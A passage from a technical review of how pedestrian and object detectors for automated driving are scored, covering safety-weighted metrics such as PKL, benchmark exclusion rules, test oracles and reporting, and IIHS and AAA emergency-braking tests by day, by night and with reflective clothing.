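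Filtering by time-to-collision would have excluded many of these candidates. Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking harder than 3 m/s², 42% never came within two seconds of a collision. It is unknown how many of them were real threats, since many of the critical ones were off the path.

### Weights for unusual situations

Some networks assign a class to every pixel and draw no boxes. For these, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?* (2023), add a weight w to each wrong pixel in the usual overlap measure:

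weighted IoU = TP / (TP + w × (FP + FN))

Here the weights can differ from pixel to pixel, and correct pixels keep a weight of 1 because they pose no risk. An ordinary IoU of 0.47 drops to 0.37 if every wrong pixel has a weight of 1.5. The weighting is meant to draw attention to corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations that often occupy only a small part of the image.

The weight combines five criteria: how many vulnerable people are nearby, how uncertain the network's prediction is, whether the predicted class is in an unusual place, how much confusing one kind of object with another would cost in an accident, and the time to collision. This cost is in dollars and depends on which kinds are confused.

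The uncertainty criterion works against safety in one respect, because it gives errors a high weight where the network is unsure and a low weight where it is confident. This makes sense for finding images that are difficult for the network. But if the network confidently labels a pedestrian as road, nothing in its output indicates the mistake to the rest of the car, and the metric reduces the penalty for that error. The other four criteria may compensate, but a score meant for selecting training images is not necessarily suitable for judging safety.

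### Comparing plans instead of boxes

All these weights need a person to decide in advance what makes an error dangerous. Philion and colleagues wanted to learn this from driving data. Their planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how much a detector's errors would change a car's plans, in four steps:

1. Train a planner, a neural network that receives a map and the objects from the last two seconds and predicts where the car will be over the next four. Its output is a probability for every cell of a grid, at quarter-second intervals.
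2. Run the planner with the true objects.
3. Run it again with the detector's objects.
4. Measure the difference between the two predictions at each future moment and add up the differences.

As a formula, with p for the planner's predicted probabilities and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

PKL = Σ D( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

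Suppose there are only two possible positions, "stopped" and "driven on". Given the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses a parked car in a side street, the probability stays at 90% and the divergence is 0. If it misses a pedestrian on the crossing and the probability of stopping falls to 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), researchers then take the mean and the median of the divergence over all the samples in a dataset.

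In the deletion experiment, PKL penalised missing vehicles more when they were closer or faster, although it had no explicit rule to do so. Philion and colleagues also built pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked differently, and asked people online which was more dangerous. In 730 responses about 75 scenes, people's choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This is some evidence for PKL, but the scenes were chosen because the metrics disagreed, the respondents were not driving experts, and some of their comments suggest that they had misunderstood the task.

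PKL and mAP rank the three detectors in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) in the same order. The two metrics diverge in particular conditions, including dense traffic, junctions, rain and darkness. One detector, MEGVII, had an mAP of 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was barely moving, but its PKL was ten times worse in the second case (1.35 against 0.13). A stationary car will usually stay where it is for the next few seconds, whatever its detector misses.

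PKL inherits the planner's faults. If cyclists have no effect on the planner's output, a detector that misses every cyclist can still get a perfect score. The original planner's most likely position was 1.27 metres from the true one on average, and it had no route to follow, so it could not predict which way the car would turn at a junction. PKL also did not penalise several phantom pedestrians beside a car waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi needs to detect people on the pavement, and they do not recommend PKL as the only measure.

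*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) argues that comparing plans is not enough. A traditional planner assigns a cost to each possible action and picks the action with the lowest cost. A phantom object may change the costs drastically without changing which action has the lowest. PKL then shows almost no error, while the paper's own measure, which compares the costs, shows a large one. Whether that error matters depends on what the score is for. The car did the right thing in this scene, but it might not have done so if the phantom had been a metre further to the left. Comparing costs therefore gives an early warning that comparing plans misses, but it requires a planner with explicit costs, which many learned planners lack.

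### Do the scores track driving?

A safety-aware metric can match intuition and still fail to predict how a car drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this by connecting each of 16 lidar detectors to the same planner and running it on 36 routes in busy traffic in the CARLA simulator. They correlated the detectors' scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines how much of the route the car completed with its collisions and traffic violations. Correlations are given here without their signs, so 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

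| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary average precision predicted collisions well, and better than either planner-based measure. This is surprising because those measures used the same planner that was driving the car. Unlike PKL, however, they measured the distance in metres between the two planned paths, and a one-metre deviation can be harmless on an empty road but fatal next to a cyclist. Averaging over all frames may also have hidden the few in which the difference mattered.

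Weighting average precision by the inverse of distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of their routes.

The ranking of the metrics is less certain than it looks in the table. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and the interval for 0.805 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93. The 16 detectors are also only eight designs, each at two stages of training. The study does show that a detector that is better overall tends to produce better driving. This is compatible with the reversal between detectors A and B, which requires one detector to be better nearby and the other to be better far away. Because the routes had ordinary simulated traffic, the correlations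 provide little information about rare scenarios.

Developers use metrics instead of testing every detector in simulated drives because metrics are much faster. Calculating them took about four minutes, while the simulated drives took three days per detector.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also compares its metric with collisions in simulation. The metric needs no planner because it sets simple geometric conditions for the predicted boxes. The idea is that if a box covers the whole object as seen from the car, a car that avoids the box will also avoid the object.

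### Better detection, worse braking

Results on an individual frame can be quite different from an average over 36 routes. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detectors on low-resolution and high-resolution versions of the same images and passed both sets of detections to programs that decide how a car should brake or steer. They scored each decision against the correct one for the objects actually present.

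In one frame, the detector misses a bus at low resolution and finds it at high resolution, which is an improvement by any detection metric. But the bus is beside the car's path, and the system estimates its position wrongly from the image, so the car brakes hard for no reason. In another frame, the bus is in the car's path, and detecting it makes the car slow down as it should.

Most of the changes had no effect. On nuScenes, the higher resolution changed the braking loss, Cong and Luong's measure of how bad a braking decision is, in only 273 of 3,376 frames. But across datasets and driving programs, 34% to 62% of the changes that did have an effect made the decision worse. Cong and Luong also compared four measures of detection quality with the quality of the decision. On nuScenes, in 25% to 51% of the frames where both changed, one improved while the other got worse.

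These percentages probably overstate the problem for a well-equipped car. The detectors had no extra training on driving images, and the main experiments estimated distances from a single camera, which is why the bus ended up in the wrong place. Each frame was also a separate decision, so the car could not correct a mistake half a second later. But detection can improve while the decision gets worse whenever the next program in the chain mishandles the new information. The same improvement can help one planner and harm another, so a planner-based score applies only to a particular combination of detector and planner and may not hold after an update to either.

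### Scores for whole driving systems

Researchers have more experience with this problem in networks that go straight from camera images to a planned path. The easier way to test such a network is open-loop, where it plans a path for recorded scenes and the recording continues regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the network controls a simulated car, and its actions affect what happens next.

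*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds that the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path poorly predicts closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of −0.36 that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The NAVSIM benchmark score, which is based on criteria such as the planned path's collisions and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems. Even so, the system ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth in the closed-loop test.

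The parts of such a score that measure danger can be poor guides to closed-loop performance. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 randomly chosen training stages of a driving network. The overall score and the measure of progress rose with closed-loop performance, while the measures for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe time-to-collision fell. The paper suggests that this happens because recorded drivers do not react to the car. For example, if the network pulls out in front of a driver who would slow down in real traffic, the test can count a collision because the recorded driver keeps going.

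Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, report an even weaker relationship between offline and closed-loop results than earlier studies found. Their metric accounts for the network's uncertainty and improves the correlation by more than 13%.

None of these three studies tests a detector on its own, and results from simulators may not hold on real roads. Still, they give reason not to trust a metric just because its components seem related to safety. The evidence for detectors is more favourable, but it comes mainly from Schreier and colleagues' study of 16 detectors with a single planner.

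### A weighted average is still an average

Every set of weights involves disputable judgements. Gamerdinger and colleagues use a formula for pedestrian injuries in which the risk rises with age as well as speed. At 50 km/h, it gives a missed 80-year-old a severity of 0.74 and a missed ten-year-old 0.51. Older people are more easily injured by the same impact, but crash statistics cannot show whether a detector should be penalised about a third less for missing a child than for missing an old person in the same place. The factors of 16 and 4 for the worst errors are also choices, as are the dollar amounts in Breitenstein and colleagues' metric.

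Weighting all errors equally is also a choice of weights. The break-even weight, such as the 6 for detectors A and B, is often enough to decide which detector is better. If the ranking of two detectors changes within the range of weights that reasonable people might defend, the developers should report that range instead of a winner.

Weighting errors by danger doesn't expose failures on a dangerous slice that the weights leave out. If a near pedestrian counts 20 times as much as a far one, A's weighted recall is 95.9% and B's is 91.6%, so A correctly ranks higher. In a test set ten times larger, with the same recall at each distance, A would miss ten of the 1,000 near pedestrians. Even if those ten were the only wheelchair users among the 1,000, A's weighted recall would still be 95.9%, the same as if it had missed ten near pedestrians at random.

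The developers could count wheelchair users ten times as heavily as other near pedestrians. A's score would fall to 90.3%, and B, if it finds nine of the ten, would be ahead again with 91.5%. But the developers would first have to know which pedestrians use wheelchairs, and they could then report that A found 0 of 10, which is more informative than either percentage.

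## Choosing metrics so that two results can be compared

A result such as "found 0 of 10 wheelchair users" depends on unstated rules about which people belong among the ten, how close a predicted box has to be to a person, and whether a box that appears half a second late still counts. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for the mechanism that judges whether an output is right or wrong. Two teams with different oracles can test the same detector on the same recordings and publish different recalls without either making a mistake.

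*Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the decisions that go into an oracle for driving perception. Hoss filled in the checklist for the nuScenes tracking benchmark and for an earlier study of his own, which he found had left several of its rules unpublished. He also concludes that definitions of hits and misses can't be completely objective because annotators have to use their judgement; developers can still write down the rules they used.

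### Who gets a label

Annotators for *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a pedestrian benchmark built on the Cityscapes street scenes, sorted about 35,000 people by posture. 83% were walking, running or standing, 10% were riding and 5% were sitting. Only the first group counts in the standard score. A wheelchair user is a sitting person under this definition, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user in the images without changing its published miss rate. EuroCity Persons, a benchmark hosted by TU Delft, also leaves out people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass, so it would not count the person lying on the road in Gong and colleagues' simulated accidents.

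Labels also depend on what the annotators can see. In nuScenes, an object needs at least one lidar or radar point to get a label. A drone filming from above would also record a cyclist hidden from the car by a truck. Hoss gives arguments for and against counting that cyclist as a miss. One argument for counting it is that the car might have tracked the cyclist before the truck got in the way, or picked up a radar echo from under the truck. An argument against is that a cautious planner should assume that someone may be behind a truck anyway.

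### Leaving people out of the score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom 700 are clearly visible and 300 are small or partly hidden. A detector finds 665 of the first group and 90 of the second, and also reports 45 people who don't exist. Its scores depend on what the testers do with the 300:

| Treatment of the 300 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them | 75.5% | 94.4% |
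| Ignore them | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Delete their labels | 95.0% | 83.1% |

Deleting the labels turns the 90 correct detections into false positives, so benchmarks usually ignore such people instead. Whether the detector finds or misses them then has no effect on its score. If an update made the detector miss all 90, its recall would still be 95.0% and its precision 93.7%.

Testers also need a rule for predictions near a size cutoff. When a score covers only people at least 50 pixels tall, a detector may still draw a 48-pixel box around a 52-pixel person. Removing all boxes under 50 pixels before matching turns this detection into a miss. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues used that rule in an early version of the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. *Pedestrian Detection* (2011) replaced it with a more tolerant one because the old rule made detectors look worse than they were. Results from before and after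 the change are not comparable, even though the benchmark kept its name.

### The "reasonable" pedestrians

The Caltech benchmark, recorded from a car in the Los Angeles area, is also the source of the best-known exclusion rule in pedestrian detection. The benchmark's score is the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of a detector's miss rates at nine confidence thresholds. Testers choose the thresholds so that the detector produces between one false positive per hundred images and one per image.

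Dollár and colleagues tested 16 detectors, the best of which had a log-average miss rate of 83% on all labelled pedestrians. They called performance on distant or heavily hidden people "abysmal" and based their main comparison on an easier "reasonable" subset of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. The best miss rate on this subset was 51%.

This was a sensible way to rank the detectors of the time, which would otherwise have all scored between 83% and 100%, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim. The median pedestrian in the dataset is 48 pixels tall, so the height rule alone excludes more than half of them. With the Caltech camera, a 1.8-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres, which a car at 55 km/h covers in 2.4 seconds. Dollár and colleagues themselves argue that detection matters most between 30 and 80 pixels, because a person 80 pixels tall is only 1.5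 seconds away.

Results for a single detector, a Faster R-CNN trained on Caltech images, show how much the rules matter. Zhang and colleagues scored it on the Caltech test images in five ways:

| Test labels | Pedestrians counted | IoU required | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | "reasonable" | 0.5 | 5.8% |
| Original | "reasonable" | 0.5 | 10.3% |
| Corrected | "reasonable" | 0.75 | 30.6% |
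| Original | 30 to 80 pixels tall | 0.5 | 52.0% |
| Original | heavily hidden | 0.5 | 68.3% |

CityPersons uses the same 50-pixel rule, but its images have a higher resolution, so a person shrinks to 50 pixels only at roughly 80 metres. The rule about hidden people is the bigger worry here. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene in which the "reasonable" subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. The CityPersons validation images contain 3,938 labelled people, of whom 1,579 (40%) are in the "reasonable" subset, according to *Imagine the Unseen* (2024).

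Three of the CityPersons detectors that Feifel and colleagues list have nearly equal miss rates on that subset (8.7%, 8.8% and 8.8%), but on heavily hidden pedestrians they miss 32.6%, 43.9% and 46.6%. Some of that gap may come from differing definitions of "heavily hidden", since the figures come from different papers. *Imagine the Unseen* counts only people who are at least 20% visible, while *Feature Calibration Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2022) sets no lower limit.

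The EuroCity Persons leaderboard avoids some of this confusion by listing the subsets side by side. Its top entry, from 2020, has a miss rate of 4.2% on "reasonable" pedestrians, 21.6% on hidden ones and 13.9% on all. Recent detectors can still do much worse on hidden pedestrians than on visible ones. The detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians in the KITTI dataset and 27% of largely hidden ones.

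The subset can also change how detectors rank. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven from each of four designs, and scored them separately on clearly visible people within about 22 metres of the car. For this score, they counted a false positive only if it was nowhere near a real pedestrian. The design that came second on "reasonable" pedestrians came last on the near ones, with a miss rate of 2.8%, and the design that had come last moved up to second, with 1.9%.

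### Matching, area and time

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) offers guidance on metrics from more than 70 specialists, mostly in biomedical imaging. For object detection, it recommends choosing a localization criterion first, then an assignment strategy, and then a metric. The criterion determines whether a prediction is close enough to a label. The assignment strategy is needed because the criterion alone can leave ambiguities (*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, 2023). For example, if one wide box overlaps two people walking side by side, a one-to-one strategy counts one hit and one miss, while a strategy that allows several matches may count two hits.

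A strict criterion can count a useful detection as two errors. Suppose a car's lidar detects only the rear 4 metres of a 12-metre truck ahead. The predicted box has an IoU of 0.33 with the label, and its centre is 4 metres off. It fails both the usual 0.5 threshold and the 2-metre rule, so the testers record a missed truck and a false positive. Hoss uses a similar case to point out that the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind. Misclassification can have the same effect. Under the nuScenes rules, a cyclist reported in the right place as a pedestrian counts as a miss plus a false positive, but under CODA's rules it would count as a hit.

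Benchmarks also differ in the area they evaluate. The nuScenes tracking benchmark leaves out everything beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on the object class, so recall measured on it is not comparable with recall on a benchmark that includes people at 100 metres. Some tests also exclude areas away from the road. Hoss warns that a pedestrian in such an area may be running towards the junction.

Results also depend on whether a test scores frames or whole tracks. (A track is the series of positions of one object over time.) Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 40 frames at ten frames per second. One detector misses the first ten frames and another misses the last ten. Both have a recall of 75% per frame, and both score 100% if finding the person once is enough. But the first detects the person a second late, and the second loses them as the car gets close. A test should therefore also report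 the delay before the first detection and the longest gap in detection. Hoss adds that the delay should run until the detector delivers its output, because the car can't react before then.

### The operating point

Log-average miss rate averages a detector's miss rate over nine thresholds, but a car runs at only one, so a score of 10% doesn't mean that the car will miss 10% of pedestrians. Recall at a single threshold is hard to compare between detectors. A detector with 92% recall and one false positive per image is not clearly better than one with 88% recall and one false positive per ten images, because lowering the second detector's threshold might raise its recall above 92%. Testers can instead choose thresholds that give both detectors the same number of false positives and then compare recall.

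Maier-Hein and colleagues object to judging a detector at a single threshold and recommend adding a metric that covers many thresholds. This is good advice for comparing algorithms, but a safety claim also needs the result at the deployed threshold, because the car will act on the detections made at that threshold. A report can easily include both results.

Feifel and colleagues looked for a threshold at which each of their 44 detectors would find all 348 near, clearly visible pedestrians in the test images. Seven detectors missed one person even at 0.01, the lowest threshold tested. Among the detectors that found everyone, the lowest rate of false detections was 0.48 per image, or almost five per second at ten images per second. Neither figure could be predicted from the log-average miss rate. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 348 people is consistent with a true miss rate of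 up to 0.9%. Developers should choose the threshold on data other than the test images, which neither Feifel and colleagues nor Lyssenko and colleagues did.

### Comparing boxes with pixels, occupied space and plans

Some perception systems label every pixel, mark which cells of a grid around the car are occupied, or go straight from images to a planned path, instead of producing boxes. The usual matching rules don't work for these outputs, and Hoss and colleagues restricted their review mainly to lists of objects.

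One question applies to all of them: did the system report an obstacle in the car's path in time to brake? To answer it, testers mark out the strip of road that the car is about to drive over and calculate the latest distance at which a report is still useful. For a car with speed v, solving Kaul and colleagues' braking formula for distance and adding a margin gives:

distance needed = v × t + v²/(2a) + margin

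Feifel and colleagues assume a reaction time t of 0.4 seconds, gentle braking at a = 2.9 m/s² and a margin of 6 metres, most of which is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. With each term rounded up, the car needs 22 metres to stop at 30 km/h and 45 metres at 50 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects a pedestrian at 60 metres can therefore brake gently in time. Detection at 38 metres is half a second too late for gentle braking, though an emergency stop at 7 m/s² would need only about 25 metres.

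| Output | What counts as a report | Problem with the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | A box reaches into the strip near the obstacle | A badly placed box can end up outside the strip |
| Labelled pixels | Pixels of an obstacle fall inside the strip | Pixels have no distance, so testers need depth data |
| Occupied space | A cell in the strip is above the occupancy threshold | Coarse cells blur the edge of the strip |
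| Planned path | The car slows enough or steers clear | It may have slowed for another reason, such as a red light |

A system that always reports an obstacle would get a perfect score, so testers also have to count its reports when the strip is empty. They can then set the thresholds so every system raises the same number of false alarms per hour. Matching the rates is harder for a planned path, which may have no threshold to adjust.

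The common question discards a lot of information. A child and a cardboard box count the same, although only the child may start running. Five people standing together count as one obstacle. A pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out doesn't count until they enter the strip, when it may be too late to brake. The measure can therefore supplement each system's own tests but can't replace them. Metrics that compare plans, such as PKL, avoid matching, but Hoss notes that testers still need reliable labels and must decide which objects or areas matter.

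### What a report should contain

Published results often lack even a margin of error. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 image segmentation papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023. More than half gave no measure of how much performance varied, and only one gave confidence intervals. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend intervals for every metric, and US regulators require them from companies seeking approval for medical AI devices (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*).

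The choices described above suggest a minimum report for a detector:

- the exact version of the images and labels
- the rules for labels, exclusions, matching and area, preferably as shared scoring code, with the number of people excluded and the recall on them
- the deployed threshold, how the developers chose it, and the false positives it produces
- whether the score counts frames or tracks, and how late the first detections are
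- results for each slice, with the number of different people and an interval
- for a comparison, both systems' results on the same scenes

For the detector with 1,000 test pedestrians, the slice results would read "665 of 700 clearly visible people (95%, interval 93% to 96%) and 90 of 300 small or hidden people (30%, interval 25% to 35%)". These intervals assume 1,000 different people. *Occlusion for Free* reports 26 detections of only ten hidden pedestrians in one slice of its data, and calculates its intervals by resampling pedestrians instead of detections. Even a large test set doesn't guarantee a reliable interval. André and colleagues found that the number of cases needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the metric and how the testers averaged it.

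Testing both systems on the same scenes makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose an old detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians and its update finds 920. If the two results came from separate sets of 1,000 people, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, and the update might be no better. But if both detectors saw the same people, the testers can count where they disagree:

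| | Update finds | Update misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds | 890 | 10 |
| Old detector misses | 30 | 70 |

The 960 people on whom the detectors agree add nothing to the difference, and the interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 3.2 points. For scores that aren't just hits or misses, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on medical images, subtracts one system's score from the other's on each image. It then draws thousands of random samples from these differences to get an interval, and counts how many images scored better or worse. With driving data, testers should draw whole scenes instead of single frames.

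The table also identifies the ten people the old detector found but the update missed. If eight of them use wheelchairs, the developers have a reason to hold back the update, even though its recall is two points higher.

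## Track tests and crash records of pedestrian emergency braking, by day and by night

Automatic emergency braking lets researchers compare a narrow official test with the record on real roads. The system uses a camera, a radar or both to detect an impending collision, and brakes if the driver hasn't reacted. Nearly all new cars in the United States have it. Testers have driven many of them at dummies on closed tracks, and police reports show how often cars with and without the system hit people.

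### A dummy, a set speed and a crossing path

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund, began rating pedestrian braking in 2019. IIHS (2019) describes three daytime scenarios on a dry track:

- an adult dummy crosses from the right, with the car at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h)
- a child dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles, at the same speeds
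- an adult dummy is in the lane near its edge, facing away from the car, which approaches at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h)

The score depends on the average speed reduction over five runs, so a car can earn points even if it hits the dummy. This makes sense because pedestrians are much less likely to be badly hurt at lower speeds. The risk of severe injury or death is 18% at 20 mph and 47% at 30 mph, according to the American Automobile Association (AAA, 2019).

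The tests leave little time to react. In the 25 mph adult test, the car is 45 feet (14 metres) away when the dummy enters its lane. If the car started braking 0.3 seconds later, it would need to make an emergency stop, at about 6 m/s², to avoid hitting the dummy.

Nine of the first 11 small SUVs rated for pedestrian braking earned one of the two top ratings, "superior" or "advanced". The Mitsubishi Outlander was rated superior for avoiding other vehicles but only "basic" for avoiding pedestrians. Even a perfect result is weak evidence of reliability. A car that avoids the dummy in five out of five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time in that exact scene, at 95% confidence. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the current test, which uses only three runs per speed and so raises that limit to 63%.

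### The automobile association's trials

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) covers more situations. Its testers drove four 2019 sedans (a Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry) at dummies by day and by night. Adding up the individual runs gives these collision rates:

| Scenario | Speed | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing, day | 20 mph | 20 | 12 (60%) |
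| Adult crossing, day | 30 mph | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Child from between parked cars, day | 20 mph | 19 | 17 (89%) |
| Child from between parked cars, day | 30 mph | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Two adults at the roadside, day | 20 mph | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Two adults at the roadside, day | 30 mph | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Adult crossing just after a right turn, day | 15 mph | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Adult crossing, night | 25 mph | 16 | 16 (100%) |

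The 75% collision rate for an adult at 30 mph is too favourable. To limit damage, AAA repeated that test only for cars that had slowed by at least 5 mph on their first run. Only the Accord did, so it accounts for five of the eight runs. Giving each car equal weight raises the collision rate to 90%.

A car's result in one scenario did not reliably predict its result in another. The Camry stopped for the adult in all five runs at 20 mph but did not brake or warn the driver in any of its four runs with the child. Stopping for the child was difficult because the child was visible for only 1.5 to 2 seconds before the collision, but the Accord did so twice.

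No car braked for the pedestrian after the turn, and AAA concluded that the systems were not designed for that situation. At night, with low-beam headlights and no streetlights, no car braked or gave a warning in any run. Darkness may not be the only reason for the Camry's failure, because the car had also failed to respond to the adult in its single daytime run at 30 mph. The Accord's results show the effect of darkness more clearly. By day it avoided the adult in three of five runs at 20 mph and two of five at 30 mph, but at night it neither braked nor gave a warning at 25 mph.

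AAA acknowledges that the owners' manuals warn of many of these limitations. But people drive these cars at night, and AAA notes that 75% of pedestrian deaths in 2017 happened in the dark. Night performance therefore matters even if a manufacturer could use the warnings to argue that night is outside the system's operational design domain (ODD).

### The crash record

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars of the same models with and without pedestrian braking, which was optional at the time. She counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year. To allow for differences in how much people drive, she also compared the number of pedestrian crashes with the number of crashes of a type that the system cannot affect. Suppose cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes of the unaffected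 type, and cars with it have 75. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the system has prevented a quarter of the pedestrian crashes.

The methods gave similar answers, a reduction of 25% to 27% in pedestrian crashes and of 29% to 30% in those with injuries. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) breaks the result down for almost 650 of the nearly 1,500 crashes, those with detailed records:

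| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | −33% |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | −32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | −34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No difference |
| Car turning | No difference |

The crash data match AAA's trial results for unlit roads and turns. This strongly supports both findings, since the two methods have little in common.

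By then nearly half of the 2021 systems that IIHS tested had a superior rating, based entirely on daylight tests. The systems prevented many daytime crashes, but buyers could not tell from the rating how well they worked on unlit roads. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If the systems prevent a third of fatal crashes everywhere else and none there, they prevent at most 22% of the total. The real figure would be lower, because the systems also made no difference on fast roads.

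The breakdown by lighting is less certain than the overall result. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a small benefit there. People who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. Cicchino adjusted for age, gender and headlight quality, but adjustments can't completely remove such differences. The study also did not establish that cars with a superior rating hit fewer people than cars with a basic one.

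A police report can't show which part of the system failed. The camera may have missed the pedestrian, the software may have triggered the brakes too late, or the car may have braked on time but been going too fast to stop.

### Testing in the dark

IIHS then repeated its daytime scenarios in full darkness with eight small SUVs. The seven that did not rely on radar alone generally dropped from superior to advanced with high beams and to basic with low beams. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had the worst daytime result of the eight. The Honda CR-V and Volvo XC40 performed worst on low beams, even though IIHS rated their headlights "good".

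The official night test followed in August 2022. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) explains that the surrounding light must stay below 1 lux, about the level of full moonlight. The test uses the crossing adult and the adult in the lane, with separate runs on low and high beams. IIHS left out the child scenario because few child pedestrians die at night.

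Of the first 23 vehicles, 19 had an advanced or superior rating by day, but only 11 earned one at night, and four, including the Chevrolet Malibu, received no credit. Testers can repeat a night scene on a track as often as they like, whereas the night pictures in Li, Sarro and colleagues' audit included few children.

### Clothes that make people more visible

The standard test dummy always wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) instead dressed an adult dummy in black, white, a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards the dummy on a crosswalk with no street lighting, with 10 lux, and with the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

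Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers because they light up in the headlights and move in a pattern that people quickly recognise as walking. Road workers wear similar strips for this reason. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions on low beams:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
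|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
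| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the CR-V hit the pedestrian dummy in 84% of runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. With 20 lux of lighting, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for a dummy in black, but did not brake at all when reflective strips were added to the same clothes. The car's brakes, its approach speed and the dummy's path had not changed, so the failure must have come from perception. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright strips instead of a whole person, but the cause is unknown.

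The CR-V had an advanced rating in the official night test, but that rating also covers high beams and slower runs, so the two results don't contradict each other. Each percentage in the table comes from six runs at most, and Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. Still, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the strips in any run.

Their dummy wore the strips on black clothes, while road workers usually wear them on bright fluorescent ones. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested a full set of fluorescent and reflective workwear, using newer versions of its four 2019 sedans. These are the shares of night runs at 25 mph in which each car avoided the dummy:

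| Car | 2019 version, ordinary clothes | 2024–25 version, ordinary clothes | 2024–25 version, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

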